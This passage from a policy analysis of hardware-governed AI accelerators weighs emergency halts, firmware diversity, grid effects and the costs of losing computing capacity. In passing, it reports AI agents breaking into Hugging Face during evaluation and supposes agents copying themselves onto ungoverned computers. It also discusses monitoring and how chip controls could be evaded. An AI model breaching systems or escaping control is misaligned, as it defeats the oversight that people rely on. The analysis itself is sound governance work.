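| Assumed harm per hour of delay | $1 million | $100 million |
| Expected extra loss, immediate halt | $36 million | $36 million |
| Expected extra loss, staged halt | About $10 million | About $604 million |
| Cheaper choice | Test first | Halt at once |

The two choices cost the same when the harm is about $5.4 million an hour. The chance of a fault matters just as much. If earlier testing had cut that chance from 5 to 0.5 per cent, the immediate halt would be cheaper in the slow case too, at $3.6 million against about $6.4 million.

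The model leaves out what an accelerator's users lose when it is halted. The rental price doesn't include those losses, so a faulty halt probably costs more than that price, which favours testing. The model also leaves out the extra time the authority needs to correct the order if the test finds a fault. The harm continues during that time, which counts against testing.

The harm per hour is the least reliable input, because nobody can measure it in advance and a large enough guess justifies skipping every test. The estimate should include only harm that the halt would prevent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a shutdown works only if people can identify the danger in time, confine it to machines they can reach and stop it without creating a greater hazard. If the agents in the fast case had already copied themselves to ungoverned computers, an immediate halt would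 prevent much less harm.

The alarm may also be false, in which case even a faultless halt is a waste. Stopping the example fleet for a day would cost $240 million at the same price. Axios reports that when OpenAI's internal monitoring flags a dangerous agent, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the fast case, half an hour of checking would cost $50 million, so it would be worthwhile if it had at least a one-in-five chance of exposing a false alarm and avoiding the day's halt.

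OpenAI adopted this rule after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That would have left time for a six-hour test as well, although the warning time is OpenAI's own estimate, made after the breach.

### False trips in reactors and trains

A spurious trip happens when a protection system shuts down a plant that has nothing wrong with it. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in plants such as refineries, requires designers to state the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips for each automatic shutdown function and how reliably that function must work in a real emergency. The flexHEG reports set no maximum rate for spurious trips.

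The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts each reactor's unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (a little under ten months) and pays closer attention to a reactor with more than three. In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor had several a year. By 2000 the average was below one, and serious safety events had become rarer too. Operators had investigated each shutdown and repaired the causes that kept recurring. The count includes justified shutdowns as well as false trips, but the decline suggests that better engineering can reduce false trips and serious safety events together.

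Governed chips would start without decades of such experience. A reactor trip also stops only one plant, and other power stations make up the lost output, whereas a fleet-wide halt would leave no other chips to take over the work.

Restarting a system can be harder than stopping it. On 9 August 2019, two large generators disconnected from Britain's grid after a lightning strike, and the frequency of the power supply briefly fell. Protective systems shut down about 60 trains in and around London, although the trains were supposed to tolerate a dip of that size. Drivers could restart some of them, but a technician had to visit those with a newer version of the software.

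### Rehearsing the halt

The approvers could write a halt ruleset before an emergency, put it through the full staged rollout and keep it ready, so that testing would not delay the halt. They could also rehearse it at one data centre a month in a ten-minute brownout, which would cost about $20,000 each time.

A year of successful drills would be limited evidence of reliability. If each drill had the same independent chance of failing, 12 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 22 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate was below 1 per cent would take about 300 successful drills. The first drill would reveal a fault that appears every time, but no drill at a single site can reproduce the surge when 500 sites restart together. The authority would also have to repeat the tests whenever the firmware changed.

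Anyone who stole a stored, fully signed halt could use it to stop the fleet. The approvers could withhold the last required signature until the halt is needed, or require fresh approval from several people to release it. Either precaution would delay the halt by minutes.

The emergency route should carry only the rehearsed halt. CrowdStrike's fast route for urgent content also carried the routine file that caused its outage. The drawback of this restriction is that a halt written years earlier may stop more than the emergency requires, or fail to stop the dangerous work at all.

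### Halts that end by themselves

A halt order could expire after, say, 24 hours unless the approvers renewed it. When it expired, chips would go back to their previous ruleset without waiting for a message, so a mistaken order couldn't last indefinitely just because the authority's network had failed.

The American bill, in its draft text of 13 July, sets no end date for an order. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore stand for a week before the company got an answer, although the company could also go to court.

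Automatic expiry of a halt works badly against an unwilling owner. If the authority halts a chip by withholding its licence, there is no order to expire, and a chip that restarted by itself after a day without a licence would be failing open. Expiry therefore suits signed halt orders sent to owners who cooperate. Even then, a dangerous job could resume when the order expired if a dispute or an attack kept the approvers from renewing it.

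Dalrymple suggests that updates should be able to restrict future policies irreversibly, so that an authority can make believable promises. For example, it could promise that no signed halt would last more than a week. But a mistake in such a restriction could not be undone, and it might block the fix for a later fault.

### Stopping training first

Barnett and colleagues treat restricting training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training as separate abilities that an authority may need. Stopping only large training runs would do much less damage than stopping everything, because a run that saves its progress mostly loses time, whereas stopping inference would immediately cut off people who rely on a working model.

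One way to do this is to slow the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Text answers would fit through the slow links, but the data that chips exchange during a large training run would not. They propose this for checking treaty compliance, not for emergencies. A guarantee processor could perhaps impose the same limit.

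The slow links may not hold back training for long. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth produced similar results. More seriously, the danger may come from a model that already exists. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were finished models being evaluated, so halting training would not have stopped them.

### Keeping critical services running

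The American bill would require officials to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure, and to consider moving work that depends on a model to a backup system or an earlier version. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly discusses handing a function such as driving to a specialised system after a shutdown. It also lists checking emergency procedures against human error as a significant challenge.

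The authority could exempt accelerators that serve hospitals or emergency call centres. It would have to set up the exemption before the emergency, and the chips would need a reliable way to recognise exempt work. If they could not recognise it reliably, the halt would have to cover everyone, as Anthropic's suspension did in June.

Exempt chips would also be an obvious place to hide dangerous work. If 5 per cent of the example fleet were exempt, those 250,000 accelerators could perform 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in about 12 days at the training speed from the earlier examples. Restricting exempt chips to models that the approvers had signed in advance would remove most of that risk. But a hospital that had installed a newer, unsigned version of its software would then be unable to use it during the halt, so the approvers would have to keep their list of signed models up to date.

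## Whether different firmware from different vendors limits a failure

An emergency halt has to reach every chip at once, so a staged rollout can't limit the damage from a fault in it, but separately written firmware might. If each accelerator maker wrote its own code for the guarantee processor, a coding error at one company would stop only that company's chips. This depends on the companies making different mistakes, an assumption researchers have been testing since the 1980s.

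### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

N-version programming means writing several versions of a program from one specification, running them side by side and acting on the majority's answer. In theory, this makes failures far rarer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and do so independently, they both fail on only one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all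 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. In fact this happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

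About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers checked for only one of the two. The shared faults did not come from one university's teaching, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

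Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that an average single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while three of the programs, picked at random, would have lacked a correct majority on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, that second figure would have been about one.

The experiment covered one problem and used short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. The programs' length is less of a drawback here, since the rule-checking code on a guarantee processor should also be short. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Even a larger experiment might not settle whether separately written programs fail independently. Butler and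 Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never meet can produce programs that fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would get it wrong. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)<sup>2</sup>. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

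p<sup>2</sup> + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ, which is also the failure probability of a single program, and Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input. The independence formula leaves out the second term, so it is correct only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that every program handles 999 out of 1,000 inputs correctly, but 20 per cent of programs fail on the remaining one. A single program then fails on one input in 5,000 on average. If programs failed independently, two would fail together on one input in 25 million, but they actually do so on one in 25,000, a thousand times as often. A majority vote among three programs only roughly halves the failure rate. If 60 per cent of programs failed on the hard input, voting would slightly raise the failure rate, because the majority would usually be wrong.

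One of Eckhardt and Lee's examples also has an average failure rate of one in 5,000. Five versions that failed independently would bring the rate below one in a billion. With the spread of difficulty they assumed, it takes 17 versions. They had to invent that spread because nobody had measured it.

Guarantee processors will have hard inputs too, such as a job that is exactly at a limit or a clock that overflows. Missing values may be another, since the CrowdStrike and Google Cloud outages both began when a program tried to read a value that wasn't there, even though different companies had written the code.

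Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have cut the cost of writing programs so much that people have started experimenting again with multiple versions of the same program. But if every vendor used the same model to write its firmware, the versions might well share that model's mistakes.

### One bug contained, one setting shared

Ethereum, a blockchain, offers a real-world test of software diversity. Thousands of computers keep its public ledger in agreement, and their operators choose between client programs written by separate teams. Operators who put up money as a stake can run validators, which vote on each new block of transactions. A block normally becomes final, meaning practically irreversible, once validators with two-thirds of the stake have backed it. Blocks stop becoming final if a client fails while validators with more than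 a third of the stake are running it. With more than two-thirds, a faulty client could finalise an invalid ledger.

On 4 December 2025, unnecessary recalculations of the ledger's past states overwhelmed nearly all the computers running a client called Prysm. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, reports that the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks over about four and a half hours, and that voting participation fell to 75 per cent. The other clients kept working, and *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) confirms that the network never stopped finalizing blocks. The faulty code had been on test networks for a month without receiving the messages that triggered the bug.

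The balance between clients was worse afterwards. Offchain Labs cites an estimate from 12 December that a rival client, Lighthouse, may have had more than 56 per cent of the network. The same reports describe a case in May 2023 when similar messages overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku. Participation fell as low as 31 per cent, and blocks twice stopped becoming final, first for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour. Lighthouse discarded the messages and kept running.

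Diversity failed more seriously on Holesky, an Ethereum test network, on 24 February 2025. An upgrade required each client to be configured with the address of the contract that accepts validators' deposits, which differs between networks. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025) reports that three of the five teams writing the relevant type of client had not set the correct address.

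The three teams had worked from the same incomplete specification. According to ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* (2025), the specification gave only the main network's address, the Besu client used that address by default, and nobody had a procedure for comparing the clients' settings. EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* adds that some clients had an address of zero instead. Although the wrong addresses differed, they led all three clients to accept the same invalid block.

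Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that more than two-thirds of the network ran one of those three clients, so a large majority voted for the invalid block. The other two clients, Erigon and Reth, had the right address, but only about 10 per cent of the stake was on the valid version of the ledger. A majority vote would have overruled the two correct clients.

The teams corrected the setting quickly, but blocks did not become final again for nearly two weeks, according to CoinDesk's *Ethereum’s Holesky Hits Finality After 2 Weeks as Pectra Testing Continues* (2025). Computers joining the network kept following the version of the ledger with the most votes, which was the wrong one. Accelerators don't have to agree on a shared ledger, so correcting the setting should restore them faster.

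On a call about the recovery, one developer proposed a single configuration format for every client. This would make it harder to leave out a value, but if the clients also shared one file, a wrong value in it would reach all of them.

Having several versions can also help engineers find bugs before they do damage. Three days after Holesky failed, a bug report showed that two clients, Nethermind and Geth, gave different results for a cryptographic calculation. Nethermind passed all three test cases and Geth passed only the first, according to *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025). An authority could run each draft ruleset on every vendor's firmware and investigate any job whose results differed. It would still need planted jobs with known answers, because versions that share a fault will give the same wrong result.

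### The monoculture argument

The best-known case for software diversity dates from 2003, when the security researcher Dan Geer and six co-authors argued that Microsoft's dominance had exposed most of the world's computers to the same attacks. They compared this to a farming monoculture, in which one disease can destroy the whole crop. Critics, including the security engineer Marcus Ranum, thought they had overstated the danger. A common objection is that every additional system costs money to maintain and needs its own experts, so an organisation may end up with several badly run systems instead of one well-run system.

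The CrowdStrike outage supports Geer's side, since the faulty file left Mac and Linux computers running. For governed chips, though, diversity has another drawback. With five versions of the firmware, the authority has five chances to leave a hole, and an owner who wants to escape the rules needs only one, because the owner can then buy that vendor's chips.

### What one vendor's bug could stop

Using different firmware from each vendor can confine a crash or a miscounted operation to one vendor's chips. A mistaken rule would still affect every vendor's chips, because every correct implementation will enforce it. A mistyped limit would stop chips from all the vendors, and so would a missed renewal if they all depended on one licence service.

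Even for coding errors, having different firmware from different vendors gives limited protection because one company sells most of the chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Nvidia chips provide over 60 per cent of AI computing capacity. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The last column assumes that the example fleet's 5 million accelerators are equally powerful and divided among the companies in the same proportions.

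| Vendor | H100 equivalents shipped | Share | Accelerators in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million | 65.5% | About 3.3 million |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% | About 1.1 million |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | About 250,000 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | About 245,000 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | About 146,000 |

A bug in firmware common to all Nvidia's chips could therefore stop roughly 60 to 65 per cent of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, with Nvidia's the most reliable and Amazon's the least. If Nvidia's figure is right and all the others are off by that factor in the same direction, Nvidia's share of the quarter's shipments could be as low as 56 per cent or as high as 74 per cent.

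The shares may also be changing. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Google's partner Broadcom doubled its TPU shipments, measured by computing capacity, between the second and third quarters of 2026. Nvidia's share will have fallen unless its own shipments grew as fast.

Suppose that each firmware implementation has a 1 per cent chance each year of a bug that stops every chip using it. If all vendors share one implementation, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing all capacity. If five vendors each have their own, and the bugs are independent, that chance falls to one in 10 billion, but the chance that at least one vendor's chips stop rises to 4.9 per cent. The average loss is 1 per cent of capacity a year in both cases. The chance of losing more than half of capacity also stays at 1 per cent, because Nvidia's chips alone make up more than half.

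To reduce that risk, Nvidia would need at least two separately written versions of the firmware for its own chips. If half of the chips ran each version, the largest loss from one bug would fall to about a third of total capacity. Using different versions for different chip generations might be easier to arrange, though the engineers would have to avoid copying the old code into the new version.

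Differences in firmware across the world's chips may also do little for a particular owner. A company that has only one vendor's chips loses the use of them all when that vendor's firmware fails, and it may not be able to move its work to another vendor's hardware at short notice.

### The case for one open implementation

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open source, so that rival states can check it for hidden surveillance and deliberate security holes. They also want flexHEG to work with different types of accelerator, and discuss adding separately made components to existing accelerators. These goals favour one design that many vendors can use. Auditors could concentrate on one program instead of five, and would not have to examine firmware on each company's proprietary chip, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be harder.

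Formally verifying one program also takes less work than verifying several. Formal verification means proving mathematically that code does what its specification requires for every possible input. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, after years of work. A proof like this could rule out many of the coding errors that diversity is meant to contain. It would not have prevented the Holesky failure, because a program can match its specification even when the specification leaves out an address.

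A shared implementation would also treat states more equally. Two vendors' firmware might count the same training run differently. If one version counted 5 per cent too many operations, its users would reach a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations after performing only about 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A government whose companies relied on that version might suspect that the error was deliberate.

A single open implementation with a staged rollout seems the better choice for the code that interprets rulesets. Staging can catch an ordinary crash after it has affected 0.6 per cent of the fleet, whereas separate firmware for each vendor might still let it stop every Nvidia chip. The case for diversity is stronger for faults that staging misses, such as a counter that overflows months later, and for permanent start-up code, which nobody can correct. A second, independently designed version of the start-up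 code would be worth paying for, even if both versions had formal proofs.

### Several guarantee processors on one chip

Firmware can also differ within a single accelerator. The voting guarantee processors that Petrie and Aarne mention would apply N-version programming to each chip. If three teams each wrote a version of the firmware, the other two versions would outvote one with a bug, and the chip would keep working.

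Using only two guarantee processors would make false shutdowns more likely. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that compares two programs and turns the signals red if their outputs differ, which is sensible because a stopped train is usually safe. Under the same rule, the chip would stop if either processor wrongly blocked work, roughly doubling the rate of false shutdowns if their faults were independent. With three, majority voting can override one faulty processor, as with tamper sensors, but not a fault that two of them share.

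Rival states might each want to supply one of the three processors, so that none had to trust the others' hardware. Petrie and Aarne warn that somebody who compromised one processor could use it for sabotage. If all three had to approve every job, a state that supplied a compromised processor could shut down its rivals' chips at any time. If only two approvals were needed, that state would have to control a second processor, but an owner trying to escape the rules would have to defeat only two processors instead of three.

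The circuit that counts the votes would also need protection, since a fault there could block the chip however the processors voted. It should record every disagreement, because an outvoted processor may have a bug that will matter after the next update or, as on Holesky, may be the only one with the right setting.

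## What a sudden loss of AI computing capacity would do

A firmware bug in all Nvidia chips could stop more than half of the world's AI computing capacity. No accident has come close to that, so any estimate of the damage has to combine figures on who has the chips with reports of smaller outages and of times when data centres suddenly stopped drawing power.

### Who has the chips and who uses them

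Google held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the amount added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the total would be about 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, though new chips can take weeks or months to come into use.

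If each of its accelerators matched an H100, the example fleet would have as much computing capacity as Google had at the end of 2025, or a tenth of the total projected for a year later. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says that AI computing used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand of a little over 30 GW. The fleet's 7.5 GW would be about a quarter of that peak. Its share of the power is larger than its share of the computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt.

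It is less clear where the chips are. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has only three of the 60 largest sites. But those 60 sites, some of them unfinished, account for only about 27 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't estimate where the rest is.

The companies that depend on AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading AI developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents in December 2025. OpenAI probably used the most, at about 1.7 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, so a lockdown of Microsoft's or Amazon's chips could stop their services.

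ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how much they depend on it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes would lose very little in an outage, while a company whose software agents handle customer orders could lose a day's business. Nobody seems to have counted how many users there are of each kind.

### Training runs and live services

After a stoppage, a training run can resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. The run still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

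A two-week lockdown would delay a training run by about two weeks and destroy perhaps an hour of work. To avoid the delay, the developer would have to move the checkpoint to other chips, and a run on 100,000 accelerators would need about 100,000 spare ones.

Training can resume from a checkpoint after an outage, but inference often can't be postponed, because a user such as a call centre needs answers immediately. The developer can, however, use its research chips to serve customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and inference. In principle, OpenAI could have lost about half of its chips that year and kept its products running by stopping all research, provided the surviving chips suited the work.

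### Substitution when one provider fails

On 10 June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's GPU servers from the network. The disruption lasted more than ten hours, and at its worst about a third of ChatGPT requests failed. This is the closest precedent for an update that takes accelerators out of service, based on OpenAI's account of the cause.

People who needed a chatbot that day could use Claude or Gemini. Companies that send requests through a routing service such as OpenRouter can switch providers automatically. Switching worked because the rival services ran on different servers and software. It may have worked less well in June 2024, when Claude and Perplexity failed on the same morning as ChatGPT. TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users might have overloaded the other two services by rushing to them, but the companies didn't confirm it.

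Amazon's cloud region in Virginia failed on 20 October 2025 after a software fault deleted the network address of a central database. The AI search company Perplexity went down, along with Snapchat, Signal and many other services. Amazon's report describes a lease failure that a chip authority should take seriously. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one and must renew it every few minutes. The renewals depended on the failed database, so leases expired. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but customers couldn't start new ones. When the database came back, so many servers needed new leases that the leases expired again before the system could finish issuing them. Restoring the leases took about three more hours.

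Companies with copies of their systems in other regions could move their work there. In London a year later, shifting work to copies elsewhere overloaded the two zones that still had power.

Surviving chips can take over the work of failed ones only if they have enough spare capacity. If demand uses a share u of total capacity and a share s fails, the survivors can serve at most (1 − s)/u of the demand. With u at 80 per cent, they can still meet all demand after a tenth of capacity is lost, but only 62.5 per cent of it after half is lost.

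Spare capacity is probably shrinking. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models process, grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them grows 3.4-fold. It modelled Nvidia's newest chips, about 40 per cent of the world's capacity in late 2025, running one large open model. In that model, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for fairly short requests but only 500 million for the very long requests that AI agents make. Its rough estimates of demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. After a large loss, the remaining chips might therefore be able to run ordinary chatbots but not long agent tasks. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in 2026 developers already suspected that a shortage was causing the limits on their use.

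### The effect on the electricity grid

Large amounts of computing have suddenly dropped off the grid before. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the first well-documented case. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids.) On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrester in Virginia caused six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres had equipment that switched them to backup power after three dips in a minute. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, equal to 100 sites in the example fleet. Most of that demand did not return for hours because someone had to reconnect each site by hand.

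The grid's frequency rises after such a loss because power stations briefly produce more than customers use. The surplus speeds up their spinning generators, and the frequency follows the generators' speed. In 2024 it reached 60.047 Hz instead of the normal 60.

A sudden loss of load also raises voltage. Heavily loaded power lines pull the voltage down, so operators connect banks of capacitors to hold it up. When the load disappears, the capacitors stay connected and push the voltage too high. In 2024, the voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, and operators had to disconnect capacitors to bring it down.

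A much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. The grid operator PJM reports that a line failure in Northern Virginia caused data centres using 2,970 MW to switch to backup power. The resulting rise in voltage took another 1,099 MW of demand off the grid. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4 per cent. Operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the grid suffered no serious harm.

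The loss of the whole example fleet would be about twice as large as the 2026 event and five times as large as the one in 2024. If all 7.5 GW were on the same eastern grid, scaling up the 2024 figures gives a frequency of roughly 60.25 Hz, at which most generators should stay connected. Voltage is the greater worry if many of the sites are close together, because voltage changes could cause neighbouring data centres with working chips to disconnect. Frequency would also rise much more on a smaller grid, such as Britain's.

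These figures are probably somewhat high, because locked chips would still draw some power and cooling systems would slow down gradually. A lockdown would also not start with an electrical fault. However, the Virginian data centres kept computing on their own generators, whereas locked chips would do no work.

The speed of the loss matters as much as its size:

| How the example fleet stops | Demand lost |
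|---|---|
| 90-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates | 83 MW a day |
| A bad ruleset spreading over 46 minutes | About 160 MW a minute |
| Ten-minute licences | 750 MW a minute |
| All licences expire together | 7,500 MW at once |

Grid operators would hardly notice the first of these. Spreading out expiry dates gives engineers time to repair a licence service and also protects the electricity supply.

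POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by a data-centre engineer at Amazon, attributes the events in Virginia to thousands of nearly identical protective devices that nobody had coordinated. Each device worked properly, but "correlated design produced correlated tripping". NERC (2026) has found similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines.

### Restarting without a second accident

NERC's review of the 2024 event warns that reconnecting a large load too quickly could also cause problems. By the time the chips were ready to restart, power stations would have cut their output. If demand returned faster than the stations could increase output, grid frequency would fall. Low frequency is more dangerous to customers than high frequency because grids respond to it by automatically disconnecting some customers.

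Power demand from AI computing can change especially abruptly. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes repeated swings of more than half of a data centre's rated server load within a second.

A licence service that issued 10,000 licences a second, as in the earlier example, could bring back 900 MW of load a minute. If the grid could safely take only 100 MW a minute (an invented figure), the service would have to slow to about 1,100 licences a second, and the restart would take 75 minutes instead of eight. At $2.30 an hour for each accelerator, the idle time during that restart would be worth about $7 million, which is small compared with the cost of a blackout. The authority would need to agree on the pace with grid operators beforehand and release sites region by region.

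Some of the necessary planning has begun. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that data centres can cut their demand within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond. In May, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asked grid planners to find out how fast each large computing site can lower and raise its demand, and to study credible cases in which many sites drop out. Planners could add a chip lockdown to those cases.

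The May alert isn't binding. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards by the end of 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent the commission separate proposals in November. PJM doesn't expect the rules on staying connected through a disturbance until 2027. Those rules would not address chips that stop because of a bad ruleset.

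### What the lost computing would cost

The simplest measure of the loss is what the idle chips would have cost to rent. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which was therefore about $17 billion. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW during 2025. Based on the average of those two figures, it paid about $13 billion per gigawatt-year, or $2.30 an hour for an accelerator that draws 1.5 kW.

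An estimate based on the cost of owning a chip is lower. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a 1.1 GW data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at $35 billion. Spread over an assumed five years, that is about $1.10 an hour for each 1.5 kW, or $1.20 with electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The ranges below use $1.20 and $2.30.

| Share of the example fleet lost | Accelerators | One day | Two weeks |
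|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500,000 | $14–28 million | $200–390 million |
| 50% | 2.5 million | $72–140 million | $1.0–1.9 billion |
| 100% | 5 million | $140–280 million | $2.0–3.9 billion |

These totals rise in proportion to the chips lost, but the real damage would rise faster. Most customers could find capacity elsewhere after a 10 per cent loss, but after a 50 per cent loss they would be bidding against each other for too few chips. A hospital might be willing to pay a hundred times the normal price, and a user whose business had stopped would lose far more than the chips cost to rent.

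Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in losses, or about $635 for each of the 8.5 million computers that crashed. That is hundreds of times the cost of renting an office PC for a day. The true ratio is higher, because many of those computers belonged to companies the estimate didn't cover. Nobody knows the equivalent ratio for accelerators. It is probably lower for training, where most of the loss is delay, and for casual chatbot use, but it could be just as high for a service with no manual fallback.

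Rental value also leaves out damage to the electricity supply, the cost of sending technicians, harm to patients or others who can't claim compensation, and the loss of confidence in the governance scheme. After two weeks without their chips, some owners would try to remove the mechanism that locked the chips.

### When one country loses more than another

A failure could easily affect rival states unequally. Based on shipment figures for late 2025, and counting Huawei's chips as China's, a bug in Nvidia's firmware would stop about two-thirds of new American and allied capacity without affecting Huawei's chips. A bug in Huawei's firmware would stop Chinese capacity instead. The state whose chips stopped would have to decide whether its rival had caused the failure deliberately, probably before engineers had found the cause.

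A bloc that suddenly lost its chips would have reason to suspect the other. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc built the guarantee processors for another, the builder could hide flaws in the licensing mechanism and later use them to restrict the other bloc's chips. They also describe a design in which each bloc supplies one of two processors and the device locks if their outputs differ. Under that design, a harmless rounding difference could lock the chips, and each bloc could blame the other's processor.

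A government might be more likely to suspect an attack if its AI chips stopped working while other countries' chips kept running. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it initially thinks an accident is ten times as likely as an attack. It also thinks an accident would stop only that government's chips 20 per cent of the time, and an attack would do so 90 per cent of the time. If only its chips stop, the probability of an attack rises from 9 to 31 per cent. An accident is still more likely, but 31 per cent is high enough for some officials to argue for retaliation.

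People often mistake the cause of a failure at first, even without an international rivalry. In November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack when their own oversized file was crashing the network. A more dangerous case occurred on 9 November 1979, when a training exercise simulating a Soviet missile attack appeared on the live screens of the North American warning system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles, and the alarm ended within minutes.

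Governed chips would need a similar independent check. Each state could load the signed ruleset on a few isolated chips of its own and see whether they lock. The authority could also give every state the same logs at the same time. States would quickly learn what had failed, but they might not learn why, because a saboteur would choose a flaw that looked like an honest mistake.

Governments could agree in advance to treat a lockdown as an accident for a fixed period, say 72 hours, while a joint team investigated. The unaffected state could pause its largest training runs during that time, which would reduce the pressure on the affected state to act. The agreement would be hardest to keep if the lockdown reached military systems, so those systems should have another way to operate.

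### What would limit the damage

Older chips without the mechanism would keep working. If every new chip after a certain date were governed and the world's stock tripled each year, as it did in 2025, ungoverned chips would make up a third of total capacity after one year and a ninth after two. They would therefore give the most protection early on, when the firmware was newest and least tested. Aarne and Petrie want an international agreement to register and manage the older chips so that nobody can use them to escape the rules. The register could also show where spare capacity was available in an emergency.

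A baseline ruleset that kept approved models running would protect users and also reduce the shock to the grid. If half of the example fleet was serving approved models, a missed renewal would remove at most 3.75 GW of demand instead of 7.5 GW.

Cloud companies would need to ration the remaining capacity. They could agree beforehand to serve emergency call centres and hospitals first and to pause research and image generation. If critical services normally needed 5 per cent of the fleet's capacity, a 90 per cent loss would still leave twice what they needed. But a hospital's model would have to be ready to run on the surviving chips, possibly in another company's data centre. The hospital could test this move in advance to avoid trying it for the first time during an outage.
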